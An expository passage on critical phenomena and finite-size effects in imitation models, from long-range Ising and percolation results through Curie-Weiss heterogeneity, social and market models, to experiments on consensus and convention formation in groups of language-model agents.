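A one-dimensional simulation gives more direct support. *Long range to short range crossover in one dimension* (Sarkar, Defenu and Enss, 2025) studies random walks on a line that can jump any distance but end if they land on a site they have already visited. Sak's formula puts the boundary for these walks at σ = 1. Just above it, the error bars included both theories' predictions. At σ = 1.5, with the limit of one exponent fixed at its predicted short-range value, the remaining deviation faded with walk length to the power −0.533. The continuity account predicts −0.5. Nobody has yet isolated this kind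 of slow correction in the two-dimensional Ising model. The Ising chain can't provide this test because it has no short-range transition to cross over to, although *One-dimensional long-range Ising model* (2025) notes that Sak's formula still formally gives the right limit, σ = 1.

Experiments have not covered the disputed range either. Physicists can tune how far interactions between trapped ions extend, but according to Rong, most measurements of critical behaviour so far lie on the mean-field side.

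### What mathematicians have proved

Percolation has the strongest rigorous results. In long-range percolation, each pair of sites is linked at random with a probability that falls with distance x as x^(−(d+σ)), and the transition occurs when an infinite cluster appears. In two dimensions, the short-range η is 5/24, or about 0.208, so Sak's boundary is at σ = 2 − η = 43/24, or about 1.79. *Two-dimensional percolation model with long-range interaction* (2025) reports η ≈ 0.281 ± 0.002 at that boundary, which is above the short-range value, and a jump in η at σ = 2.

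*Dimension dependence of critical phenomena in long-range percolation* (Hutchcroft, 2025) surveys the proofs. For σ below 1, η equals 2 − σ exactly, even where the other exponents differ from their mean-field values. For any σ below d, η is at least 2 − σ, if η exists. In two dimensions, this bound rules out short-range exponents for σ below 43/24, but not in the disputed range from 43/24 to 2.

The inequality matters more in three to five dimensions, where the short-range η is slightly negative and Sak's boundary therefore lies above 2. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The 6-ε Expansion for Long-Range Lee-Yang and Percolation Criticality*, call this unphysical because q² is larger than q^σ at small q when σ is above 2. Their calculation, for dimensions just below six, keeps the boundary at 2 and gives η below 2 − σ. At d = 5 and σ = 1.9, for example, their formula gives 0.071, whereas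 the inequality requires at least 0.1. The formula is only a first approximation, but it violates the inequality throughout its range.

If the simulations Hutchcroft cites are right, the inequality also implies that the boundary for three-dimensional percolation lies above 2, contrary to the claim that it is 2 in every model and dimension. Critical clusters in these simulations have a fractal dimension of about 2.52, so by the usual relation between exponents, 2 − η_SR is 2 × 2.52 − 3, or about 2.04. At σ = 2.02, the inequality allows 2 − η to be at most 2.02, so the system cannot yet have short-range exponents. The boundary can lie above 2 because fluctuations change the short-range term from q² to q^2.04, which is smaller than the long-range term q^2.02 when q is small.

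No comparable proof exists for the two-dimensional Ising model. The block calculation and the results on percolation favour Sak, while the largest simulations still favour 2. The difference hardly matters for a small population. At σ = 1.75, the predicted η is 0.25 and the measured one is 0.335. This gap changes the average of m² by about 18% when the grid becomes ten times as wide and the population a hundred times as large.

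### All-to-all contact with unequal imitation

When every unit sees the average of all the others, distance drops out altogether. The Curie-Weiss equation m = tanh(Km) assumes that everyone imitates equally strongly. If each unit has its own K, fixed for good, the average state is

m = mean(tanh(Km)),

where "mean" stands for the average over all units. For small m, the approximation used for the Curie-Weiss model gives

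m ≈ mean(K) m − mean(K³) m³/3.

A majority can first sustain itself when the coefficient of m on the right reaches 1, so the threshold is mean(K) = 1. Dividing by m and rearranging gives the size of the majority just above it:

m² = 3(mean(K) − 1)/mean(K³).

Unequal imitation changes how much order there is at a given distance from the threshold, but order still grows as the square root of that distance, an exponent of 1/2. The same is true of the bell-shaped preferences considered earlier. Suppose half of the units have K = 1.8 and the other half K = 0.3. The mean is 1.05 and mean(K³) is 2.93, so m is about 0.23, a split of 61–39. If all units have K = 1.05, m is 0.36, a split of 68–32. The majority is smaller in the mixed population because the strong imitators respond less than proportionally once a majority has formed.

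This equation is also the same whether the values of K are quenched or annealed. If every unit drew a new K from the same distribution at each step, the average response to a given m would not change. In a large population, all-to-all contact by itself thus gives the mean-field class, because the other units affect each unit only through m. An experimenter who finds an exponent of 1/2 in such a population therefore learns little about its members.

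Contrarians are units with negative K in the same equation. If 30% of the units oppose the majority as strongly as the other 70% follow it, mean(K) is 0.4 times the common strength, so the threshold for that strength rises from 1 to 2.5. The exponent is still 1/2. A few very strong contrarians can instead make order appear in a jump. With 90% of units at K = 1.5 and 10% at K = −3.5, mean(K) is exactly 1, but mean(K³) is about −1.25. The small-m formula fails here because the contrarians reach their full opposition while the majority is still small, and they hold back a larger majority less effectively. At this point the full equation already has a stable majority of about 67–33.

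### Heavy tails and hubs

Even if every K is positive, the square-root law requires mean(K³) to be finite. A few extreme imitators can make it infinite. If the share of units with a given K falls as K^(−τ) for large K, mean(K) is finite when τ is above 2, but mean(K³) is finite only when τ is above 4.

Between these values, the cubic term has to be replaced. Subtract m = mean(tanh(Km)) from mean(K) m to get

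(mean(K) − 1) m = mean(Km − tanh(Km)).

The right-hand side measures how far the units fall short of a proportional response. For small m, only units with K of about 1/m or more fall short by much. Substituting x = Km in the average over the tail gives

mean(Km − tanh(Km)) ∝ m^(τ−1) ∫ x^(−τ)(x − tanh x) dx.

The integral is a finite number for τ between 2 and 4. Dividing both sides by m leaves mean(K) − 1 ∝ m^(τ−2), and so

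m ∝ (mean(K) − 1)^(1/(τ−2)).

The exponent is 2/3 at τ = 3.5 and 1 at τ = 3, where order grows in direct proportion to the distance from the threshold. At τ = 4 it is 1/2 again, with a logarithmic correction. The population still responds to a single average, but the exponent depends on the proportion of extreme imitators.

Networks with hubs behave in a similar way. Let a unit with k contacts respond to the sum of their states, with strength J per contact, so that hubs respond most strongly. Hubs also have more influence, because a randomly chosen link leads to a unit with probability proportional to its number of contacts. If u is the average state found at the end of a link,

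u = mean(k tanh(Jku))/mean(k).

The threshold is at J × mean(k²)/mean(k) = 1, where k is a unit's number of contacts, and the cubic term contains mean(k⁴). If the share of units with k contacts falls as k^(−γ), the extra factor of k makes the tail one power heavier, so γ − 1 replaces τ.

| Tail exponent γ of the number of contacts | Threshold in an infinite network | Growth of order past the threshold |
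|---|---|---|
| above 5 | yes | exponent 1/2 |
| between 3 and 5 | yes | exponent 1/(γ − 3), for example 1 at γ = 4 |
| between 2 and 3 | none, order at any level of noise | no critical point at finite noise |

This derivation treats each unit's contacts as a random sample of the whole network. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes, 2008) gives the same exponents for large random networks with fixed links, though the threshold is slightly different. Symmetry and dimension are enough to determine the exponents on a grid, but on these networks one also has to know how common hubs are.

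Every real network has a largest hub, which limits all of these averages. In a network of N units with at least two contacts each, the largest hub has roughly 2N^(1/(γ−1)) contacts. For γ = 4, that is about 9 contacts among 100 units and 200 among a million. For γ = 2.5, mean(k²) grows with N, and the threshold for J drops from about 0.06 in a network of 1,000 units to 0.005 in one of a million. The changed exponents appear only when the largest hubs respond at nearly full strength while most units respond proportionally. If the largest hub has 9 contacts and the least connected unit has 2, this holds over hardly any range.

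## Small populations and the blurring of transitions

The critical exponents described so far apply to infinite populations. In a finite population, any average, such as the mean size of the majority, is a sum over a finite number of arrangements of the units. Under ordinary noise, which always gives every unit some chance of picking either option, the probability of each arrangement changes smoothly with the imitation strength K, so the average does too and cannot have a jump or a corner. Physicists call this smoothing of a sharp transition "rounding". Without noise, the average can jump even in a small population.

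Physicists can usually ignore finite-size effects in ordinary matter. Toral and Tessone point out in *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* that a piece of matter contains around 10²³ particles, whereas realistic social models have hundreds or thousands of members, and at most a few million.

### How wide the blur is

In the Curie-Weiss model the rounding can be worked out by hand. The probability that N units have the order parameter m is proportional to the number of ways to split them, which is largest for an even split, times e^(KNm²/2), which favours agreement. For small m the product is roughly e^(−N f(m)), with

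f(m) = (1 − K)m²/2 + m⁴/12.

The minima of f are the stable splits found earlier, which are m = 0 below the threshold and the two majorities above it. At K = 1 the first term vanishes and the probability is proportional to e^(−Nm⁴/12). *Non-uniform bounds for non-normal approximation via Stein's method* (2025) states the corresponding theorem. The probability depends on m only through Nm⁴, so |m| is typically of order N^(−1/4). Its average is 0.91 N^(−1/4), compared with 0.80 N^(−1/2) if the units did not interact.

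To find the range of K that looks critical, substitute m = xN^(−1/4):

N f = −(K − 1)√N x²/2 + x⁴/12.

K and N now matter only through the product (K − 1)√N. When this product is between about −1 and 1, the population behaves much as it does at K = 1, so the critical window extends about N^(−1/2) to either side of the threshold. Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008) proved in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* that the model's settling time changes its behaviour over a window of the same order.

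| N | Half-width of the window in K | Average \|m\| at K = 0.8 | at K = 1 | at K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.056 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.66 |
| infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

The first row comes from summing over all 25 possible splits of 24 units. The average majority grows from about 65–35 to 78–22 across the window, and K = 1 does not stand out among the three values. At K = 1 the approximation gives 0.411 and the exact sum gives 0.409. This is more accurate than one might expect for 24 units, since the error bound in *Nonnormal approximation by Stein's method of exchangeable pairs* (2009) shrinks only as 1/√N.

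Rounding does not change the universality class. Plots of mN^(1/4) against (K − 1)√N coincide for different large populations, and other systems in the mean-field class give the same curve after a change of units. The class also affects how fast the majority at the threshold shrinks as the population grows. From 1,000 to 1,000,000 units, it shrinks by a factor of 5.6 with all-to-all contact. On a square grid with nearest-neighbour contact, the exact exponents imply that it shrinks as N^(−1/16), a factor of only 1.5 over the same range, so a grid of a million units at its critical point still looks strongly ordered.

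An experimenter can also estimate the threshold from finite populations, usually with the Binder cumulant, 1 − mean(m⁴)/(3 mean(m²)²). In an infinite Curie-Weiss population the cumulant is 0 below the threshold, 0.27 at it and 2/3 above it. Curves of the cumulant against K for different population sizes cross close to the threshold. *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026) uses such crossings to estimate the level of nonconformity that destroys consensus in an opinion model. The crossings are less reliable for very small populations. For 24 units the cumulant at the threshold, K = 1, is 0.34, so the curve for 24 units crosses the curve for 100 at a K a few per cent too high.

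### How long a majority lasts

Like the separate teams discussed earlier, any finite population above the threshold eventually loses its majority by chance. To switch majorities, it has to pass through an even split, which is roughly e^(−NB) times as likely as either majority, where B = f(0) − f(m) is the barrier. At K = 1.2 the majorities are at m = ±0.66. The small-m expansion is too inaccurate at these values, but the exact expression gives B = 0.0241.

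| N | e^(NB) at K = 1.2 | Average number of rounds to reverse a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.8 | 48 |
| 100 | 11 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | about 7 × 10¹¹ |

In one round, each unit updates once on average. For 24 units, 48 rounds is the exact average time to go from a 21–3 majority to a 3–21 one. The times for larger populations come from a standard approximation, about 25 rounds multiplied by e^(NB). Ding and colleagues prove that the time grows exponentially with N, and they write the same barrier as an integral. Close to K = 1, the barrier is 3(K − 1)²/4. At K = 1.2 this formula would give 0.03, which would already make the predicted time for 1,000 units several hundred times too long.

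In a run of 100 rounds, then, a group of 24 would typically reverse its majority once or twice, a group of 100 usually wouldn't, and a group of 1,000 never would. Over a very long run of the small group, m would average to zero because the two majorities cancel, so the table above uses |m|.

At the threshold there is no barrier, but the population still drifts slowly. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) proves that the population needs on the order of N^(3/2) single updates to forget its starting point, or √N rounds of N updates each. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 5 rounds for 24 units and 1,000 rounds for a million.

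Because the reversal time depends strongly on N, a population can be too small or too large to follow a changing influence. Toral and Tessone simulated a model by Kuperman and Zanette in which people adopt the majority opinion of their neighbours, sometimes choose at random, and sometimes follow an advertiser whose message alternates with a period of 128 time steps. Of groups with 10, 100 and 1,000 members, the group of 100 followed the advertiser best. The group of 10 changes sides at random even without the advertiser, and the group of 1,000 changes too slowly to keep up. A population follows the advertiser best when its average reversal time is about half the advertiser's period.

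### Preferences that fail to cancel

Fixed preferences rarely cancel exactly in a finite population. If N units draw their preferences independently from a distribution of width s, the average preference is about s/√N, which acts as a weak common field h. With 24 units and s = 0.3, h is about 0.06.

At the threshold, a common field has an unusually large effect. With the quadratic term gone, the field adds a term −hm to f, and the minimum moves to where m³/3 ≈ h. This gives

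m ≈ (3h)^(1/3) ∝ N^(−1/6).

This is larger than the N^(−1/4) that noise produces, so in a big enough population at its threshold, the chance imbalance of preferences decides the outcome and noise hardly matters. The power is the same for any distribution of preferences, provided the transition is an ordinary continuous one, though the coefficients vary. *Moderate deviations for random field Curie-Weiss models* (Löwe and Meiners, 2012) quotes a theorem by Amaro de Matos and Perez with the same power. The limiting probability density in that theorem is zero at an even split, which makes sense if m is the cube root of an h with a bell-shaped distribution, since only an extremely small imbalance would leave m near zero.

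When preferences have a width of 0.3, the average |m| at the threshold is 0.27 for 1,000 units and 0.085 for a million. For identical units at their own threshold, it is 0.16 and 0.029. The effect of preferences relative to noise grows only as N^(1/12), which is 1.3 for 24 units, so both preferences and noise matter in a group that small. Preferences also widen the blurred window, which scales as N^(−1/3) instead of N^(−1/2). For 1,000 units, its width is about 0.1 instead of 0.03.

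These powers could reveal whether the differences between units are permanent, which the exponent of 1/2 cannot. If units draw new preferences at each step, |m| at the threshold still shrinks as N^(−1/4). Measurements at several sizes could therefore detect fixed preferences, although telling N^(−1/6) from N^(−1/4) takes a wide range of sizes. The experimenter also has to draw a new set of fixed preferences for each population. If exactly half of the units are instead given a preference of +0.3 and the other half −0.3, the net field is zero and |m| again shrinks as N^(−1/4).

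Collet and Dai Pra (2011), in *The role of disorder in the dynamics of critical fluctuations*, proved that random preferences also shorten the time over which critical fluctuations develop in the Curie-Weiss model, from about N^(1/2) rounds to about N^(1/4). Over that time m drifts at a constant speed, which depends on the particular sample of preferences. They compared this with the Kuramoto model, in which rotating units tend to synchronize although each has its own natural speed. In that model the time stays at N^(1/2) despite the disorder. Collet and Dai Pra conclude that the two models share a universality class only when their units are identical. So even if all-to-all contact protects the exponent of 1/2, some kinds of fixed difference between units can still change the critical behavior.

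### When one population does not represent the rest

A quantity is self-averaging if its value in one large sample is close to its average over all samples. Researchers test this by preparing many samples in the same way, measuring the quantity in each, and dividing its variance between samples by the square of its mean. If this ratio shrinks as the samples get larger, the quantity is self-averaging.

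Away from a critical point, the relative variance between disordered samples shrinks as the system size N grows, usually as 1/N. *Random polymers and delocalization transitions* explains why. When the correlation length is much shorter than the sample, the sample consists of many nearly independent parts, and their differences average out. At a critical point the correlation length is as large as the sample, so the sample can no longer be divided this way.

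In a large population with random preferences and all-to-all contact, |m| at the threshold is proportional to the cube root of the net field, which differs from sample to sample. Both shrink as N grows, but the relative spread of |m| between samples levels off at about 30% of the mean. Collet and Kraaij (2017), in *Path-space moderate deviation principles for the random field Curie-Weiss model*, likewise describe the fluctuations as non-self-averaging, because their limit depends on which preferences the units happened to receive. *Canonical equilibrium of mean-field O(n) models in the presence of random fields* (2025) reports simulations with all-to-all contact in which units can point in any direction in a plane. Near the threshold, the relative spread between samples grew with N over the sizes simulated.

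Unequal imitation causes a milder version of the same effect. With all-to-all contact, the threshold is mean(K) = 1. If individual values of K have a spread of 0.3, the mean of a sample varies by about 0.3/√N. The critical window also shrinks as 1/√N, so two samples built to sit at the threshold differ by the same fraction of the window at any size.

Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, simulated the Ashkin-Teller model of a magnet with random bonds. They found that neither the magnetization nor its response to a field was self-averaging at the critical point, though both were far away from it. Their scaling theory suggested that self-averaging at the critical point depended on an exponent. In 1996 Aharony and Harris argued instead that the relative spread between samples should approach a constant whenever disorder moves a system to a new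 universality class, and they predicted that this constant is universal. The block argument from the discussion of unequal couplings makes a constant spread plausible, since the relative disorder in such a class levels off at a fixed value under coarse-graining.

Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems*, tested this on the three-dimensional Ising model with 20% of the sites empty, using cubes of up to 64 × 64 × 64 sites and between 1,479 and 32,000 random samples of each size. The relative spread of the response approached a constant, which contradicted their earlier theory. The constant was the same with 40% of the sites empty, but it changed when they fixed the exact number of occupied sites instead of filling each site independently. It therefore depends on how the samples are prepared as well as on the universality class.

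Most of the spread arises because each sample has its own threshold, which Wiseman and Domany located at the peak of the sample's response. These thresholds scattered in proportion to L^(−1/ν), where L is the width of the cube, and the critical window of a single sample shrinks at the same rate. The scatter was about four times as large as the average shift from the infinite-system threshold, so at any fixed temperature near that threshold some samples were already ordered and others were not. When they measured each sample at its own threshold instead, the distribution was about 70 times narrower, although it still did not shrink to zero. Researchers comparing small disordered populations could likewise find each population's threshold before making other comparisons.

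### Social models that depend on their size

Rounding blurs a transition that also exists in an infinite population. In several social models, however, the transition itself shifts as N grows and eventually disappears. The table compares four cases, the first three from Toral and Tessone's review.

| Model | What the transition separates | Where it lies in a population of N | Infinite population |
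|---|---|---|---|
| Galam's model, discussion groups drawn at random | victory or defeat of the favoured opinion | at a fixed initial support, with a blur of N^(−1/2) | sharp transition |
| Galam's model, discussion among neighbours | the same | at an initial support that falls as N^(−0.48) | favoured opinion always wins |
| Axelrod's model with drift, on a flat grid | one shared culture or many | at a drift rate that falls as 1/(N ln N) | always many cultures |
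| Kirman's herding model | a lopsided split or an even one | at a rate of independent switching equal to 1/N | always an even split |

In Serge Galam's model, people meet in small groups and everyone adopts the group's majority opinion. Ties go to one favoured opinion, such as rejecting a reform. With random groups of one to five people, the favoured opinion needs 34.7% initial support to win in an infinite population. In a finite population this threshold is blurred, which is the ordinary rounding of a transition. At 33% the favoured opinion should always lose, but the curve that Toral and Tessone fit to their simulations gives it a 26% chance of winning among 1,000 people and 2% among 10,000.

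If people instead stay at fixed places on a grid and talk only to those around them, the initial share of supporters that a favoured opinion needs for an even chance of winning keeps falling as the population grows, by a factor of about nine for each hundredfold increase. A favoured opinion that starts with the same share of supporters can therefore lose in a small town and win in a large city.

Robert Axelrod's model describes how cultures spread. Each person has several traits and is more likely to copy a neighbour who already shares many of them. People also occasionally change a trait at random, which is called drift. The drift rate at which a common culture breaks up falls about 200-fold when the grid grows from 100 people to 10,000. Toral and Tessone argue that it would be misleading to say such transitions do not exist, since every real population is finite and has one. That is fair,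 but a threshold measured at one population size is then a poor guide to the threshold at another.

In Alan Kirman's 1993 model, noise itself creates the two majorities. Entomologists had found that when ants have two identical food sources, most of them crowd onto one and later switch to the other. Kirman's explanation was that ants recruit one another to their own source and occasionally change source by themselves. *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies* (Biancalani, Dyson and McKane, 2013) analyses a model of this type, in which recruitment happens at rate 1 and independent switching at a small rate ε. Recruitment favours neither source, so its effects cancel out on average, and in an infinite colony independent switching slowly restores an even split.

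In a finite colony, recruitment also produces random fluctuations. They are strongest at an even split, where ants of both kinds meet most often, and almost vanish when nearly all the ants are at one source, so the colony lingers there. For small ε, the share of time it spends at a split z is approximately proportional to

(1 − z²)^(εN − 1),

where z is the fraction of ants at one source minus the fraction at the other. The exponent is negative below N = 1/ε, which makes lopsided splits the most common, and positive above it. With ε = 0.001, a colony of 100 spends about 81% of its time at splits of 90–10 or beyond, a colony of 1,000 spends 20%, and a colony of 1,500 only 10%.

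Majorities in the Curie-Weiss and Kirman models can look the same in a short recording, but their reversal times grow differently with population size N. In the Curie-Weiss model the time grows exponentially with N. Kirman's model has no barrier, and the formulas of Biancalani and colleagues give about 1,200 rounds for 100 ants and 2,400 for 500 (with ε = 0.001 and at most about N/2 recruitments per round). They propose measuring reversal times in colonies of different sizes to test whether noise causes the ants' behaviour, which their paper leaves open. Other causes are possible. For example, *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026) adds a food source that runs down as the colony uses it, which makes the colony more likely to leave the longer it stays.

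To tell a rounded transition from an effect of finite size alone, researchers have to track the transition point as size increases and see whether it settles at a nonzero value. The range of sizes may have to be very wide. Toral and Tessone describe simulations of a growing one-dimensional surface that seemed to become rough at a definite temperature, although theory rules out such a transition. The apparent transition temperature falls as 1/ln N, where N is the number of units, so it drops only by a factor of three between a hundred units and a million. The same check applies to groups of language models, whose measured behaviour also depends on group size.

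### Markets with too many traders

Models of financial markets have the same difficulty, which affects how to interpret real data. In 1999 Egenter, Lux and Stauffer studied how simulated prices depend on the number of traders in two well-known models, one by Kim and Markowitz and one by Lux and Marchesi, as *Imitation and contrarian behavior* recounts. Real price fluctuations neither die out nor become almost periodic. In most models that simulate individual traders, however, they do one or the other as the number of traders grows, according to the review *Market Fluctuations*.

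*Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (2008) offers an explanation based on herding, in which the realistic behaviour is an effect of finite size. In its simulations, a moderate number of traders switches back and forth between two states, which produces realistic swings, while 5,000 traders remain stuck in one state. *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* describes a different market model, in which realistic fluctuations appear only near a phase transition and vanish abruptly as the system grows. It compares them to critical fluctuations in the Ising model, which persist as long as the system is smaller than its correlation length. If the comparison holds, a larger market could still fluctuate realistically, but only closer to the transition.

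Stauffer concluded instead that if these models are right and real markets still fluctuate, then perhaps a hundred or so large investors dominate them, and the millions of small ones have little effect. This is possible, but the mismatch could equally be evidence against the models. The arithmetic is sound. When traders have unequal influence, their average choice is as noisy as that of a smaller group with equal influence, whose size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of influence. If 100 investors hold half of a market in equal parts and a million others hold the rest, that size is about 400.

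## How group size affects language-model agents

When physicists compare populations of different sizes, the units follow the same rule in all of them, but language-model agents may not. If each agent's prompt lists everyone else's opinions, a larger group means a longer prompt, and an agent may respond differently to the same 60–40 split. Group size can then affect the outcome through chance, as in the Curie-Weiss model, or by changing how the agents behave.

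### When every agent sees every opinion

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, built a close counterpart of the Curie-Weiss model. The paper first circulated in 2024, and its ten language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, date from 2023 and 2024, so its results describe systems that are no longer current. Each group of N agents starts evenly split between two meaningless options, k and z. At each step, the program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, each with a random name and a current opinion. The agent is told that the others are its friends and asked which opinion it wants to support. It sees neither its own opinion nor any history, and it gets no reward for agreeing. A round consists of N such updates.

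For groups of 50, the response curve of nine of the ten models approximately followed

P = (1 + tanh(Km))/2,

which is the Curie-Weiss response curve in another form. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. In 20 runs with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity every time within 10 rounds, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

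De Marzo and colleagues call this response curve universal in the sense that the models share it. They did not measure a critical exponent, which would be 1/2 under all-to-all contact for almost any smooth, symmetric S-shaped curve that is steepest at an even split. The match with tanh is useful because a single number, K, can then describe a model's response.

The models are also biased toward some names, and strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". Such a bias acts as a field common to all agents, which would remove the transition. De Marzo and colleagues therefore swapped the two names at random as the simulation ran, so that a bias toward k favoured each side half the time. This cancels the field but also flattens the average curve, whose slope at an even split becomes K/cosh²(h), where h is the strength of the bias. For example, an agent with K = 1.2 and h = 0.5, which picks its favoured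 name 73% of the time at an even split, would appear to have K = 0.94, below the threshold of 1. For k and z the bias was too weak to matter much. For "yes" and "no" it was so strong that agents sometimes rejected even a unanimous opinion, and the curve no longer resembled tanh.

Prompt wording also mattered, at least for weaker models. Two of five prompts that made roughly the same request gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, which tanh does not describe well.

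For most models, K fell as the group grew. A simulation that started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents shows the consequence. Whenever a group had not reached unanimity after 10 rounds, the simulation split it by opinion. The large group kept splitting, but the smaller groups that resulted did not split further, including one of 25 agents that quickly agreed.

### How much imitation unanimity takes

De Marzo and colleagues count a group as coordinated only if everyone agrees. This is much stricter than asking for a lasting majority, which requires only K > 1. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent sees m ≈ 1 and picks the minority option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2K)), or about e^(−2K). The expected number of dissenters among N agents is therefore about Ne^(−2K), which is below one if

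K > (ln N)/2.

Their derivation compares the average distance from unanimity, 2e^(−2K), with the typical fluctuation of m, √(2/N) e^(−K). The two are equal at K = (ln 2N)/2, which they round to (ln N)/2. The rounding lowers K by only 0.35 but doubles the group size calculated for a given K, so group sizes based on this threshold are rough.

As N increases, the K required for unanimity rises, while the measured K of most models falls. The critical size is the N at which the two are equal. The last two columns of the table follow from the threshold and the Curie-Weiss equation.

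| Model | Critical size | K at that size | Majority with that K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 | 96–4 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | 99–1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | 99.9–0.1 |

All three models are still well above K = 1 at their critical size. A group of 80 GPT-4o agents that narrowly fails this test has about one dissenter, and most people would probably still say it had made a decision.

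The time groups took to reach unanimity fits this account. It grew slowly with N for GPT-4 Turbo and rose steeply near the critical size for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. However, the averages come from five runs or fewer, and the result for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from one run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Among the other models, the critical size grew roughly exponentially with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that humans can maintain about 200 personal relationships, and conclude that some models coordinate beyond human scale. The comparison is loose, because the agents had to agree unanimously on an arbitrary letter rather than maintain relationships.

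### Why imitation weakens in longer lists

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement of K with the original prompt and six models. Two recent reasoning models, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed the majority so consistently that K stayed at its ceiling at every group size tested. K held steady at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model, but still fell with N for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. A limit on group size is therefore not a general property of language-model agents, although a K that is flat over the sizes tested could still fall in larger groups.

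Itkin then added one sentence to the prompt stating how many agents held each opinion. GPT-4o's K stopped falling with N. DeepSeek's K had not been falling, and it did not change. He concludes that the critical size is a limit of perception, because GPT-4o follows a majority it can identify but has trouble identifying a narrow one in a long list. The added sentence also lengthens the prompt and draws attention to the majority, and he did not control for these effects separately. As a partial check, he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, without asking it to adopt one. K did not fall with N in that version either.

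This check supports him against the objection about prompt length, but it also weakens his explanation, because GPT-4o's difficulty is not simply one of perception if it can find the majority in a long list when asked. De Marzo and colleagues had run a similar control, asking models to name the most frequent letter in lists where each letter made up 40% to 60% of the total. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time with 201 letters. If its errors follow the tanh curve, that accuracy corresponds to a K of about 8, compared with 2.2 in the opinion experiment with 80 agents. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time even with 501 letters, yet it failed to follow majorities in much smaller groups. De Marzo and colleagues therefore attribute weak imitation to the social prompt, not to poor counting.

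Another possible explanation for both sets of results is that the older models can tally a long list, but do so less reliably when asked about something else. Neither paper tests this directly. One test would be to ask for the tally and the opinion in the same answer, in both orders.

Itkin also argues that the critical size is not a finite-size effect, because adding agents changes what each agent reads and therefore the rule it follows. Adding agents lowers K, and order disappears when K drops below 1. Comparing group sizes as if K were fixed would be misleading, so he recommends measuring K at each size to find where it crosses 1.

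He is right about majorities, which last in a large group whenever K stays above 1. But the K required for unanimity rises with N, even if the agents never change. The table applies the Curie-Weiss model to agents with a fixed K of 1.9, the value Itkin measured for DeepSeek.

| N | Average number of dissenters | Share of time everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.7 | 55% |
| 45 | 1.2 | 33% |
| 200 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
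| 1,000 | 27 | practically 0% |

Large groups settle at a split of about 97–3, and even a group of 45 would typically keep its majority for more than a million rounds. But groups larger than about 45 fail the unanimity test, because (ln N)/2 then exceeds 1.9. The change is a crossover, since the share of time in full agreement falls smoothly as N increases past 45.

The two criteria can rank models in opposite order. Itkin puts GPT-4o's K at about 7, far above DeepSeek's, but finds that GPT-4o loses its majority first, at about 900 agents, because its K keeps falling. In a group of 100, a K of 7 would give almost permanent unanimity, while a K of 1.9 would usually leave two or three dissenters. Which model coordinates better depends on whether a few dissenters matter. They may not matter in a vote, but they would if every agent had to use the same file format.

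Itkin's description of the original paper doesn't match its 2025 version, perhaps because he worked from an earlier one. He gives the paper's threshold as K = 1 and its critical size for Llama 3 70B as about 50, and he lists GPT-4o's as unreported. The 2025 version uses a threshold of (ln N)/2 and gives critical sizes of 30 for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Itkin's own critical sizes, about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, therefore neither confirm nor contradict the original ones. He also acknowledges that his method overestimates K in small groups, and he does not claim to match the absolute values.

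He reports that agents always followed a 75–25 majority, at every group size, but with K = 1.9 the tanh curve gives a probability of only 87% at that split. This suggests that a single K does not describe the whole response. If a model's response is weak near an even split but reliable at 75–25, a large group that starts near 50–50 stays there, while one that starts at 75–25 becomes nearly unanimous. The condition K > 1 would then apply only to groups that start close to an even split, as all the simulations of De Marzo and colleagues did.

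### Conventions formed in pairs

When an agent meets one partner at a time, its prompt is about the same length however large the group is, so group size can affect the outcome only through chance. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this case with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a short list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt describes the agent's last five meetings but does not mention a wider population.

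Groups of 24 agents with ten names to choose from settled on a single name with all four models in the study. This took up to 15 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and longer with the older Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 also reached consensus in a similar number of rounds.

Some names won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. With the names Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. Only the third figure differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. The bias comes from how the model reacts to its history. An agent that has failed twice, playing Q and then M, plays M again 55% of the time, but one that has failed playing M and then Q plays Q again only 15% of the time. Such histories arise only through interaction, so testing agents on their first choice does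 not reveal the bias.

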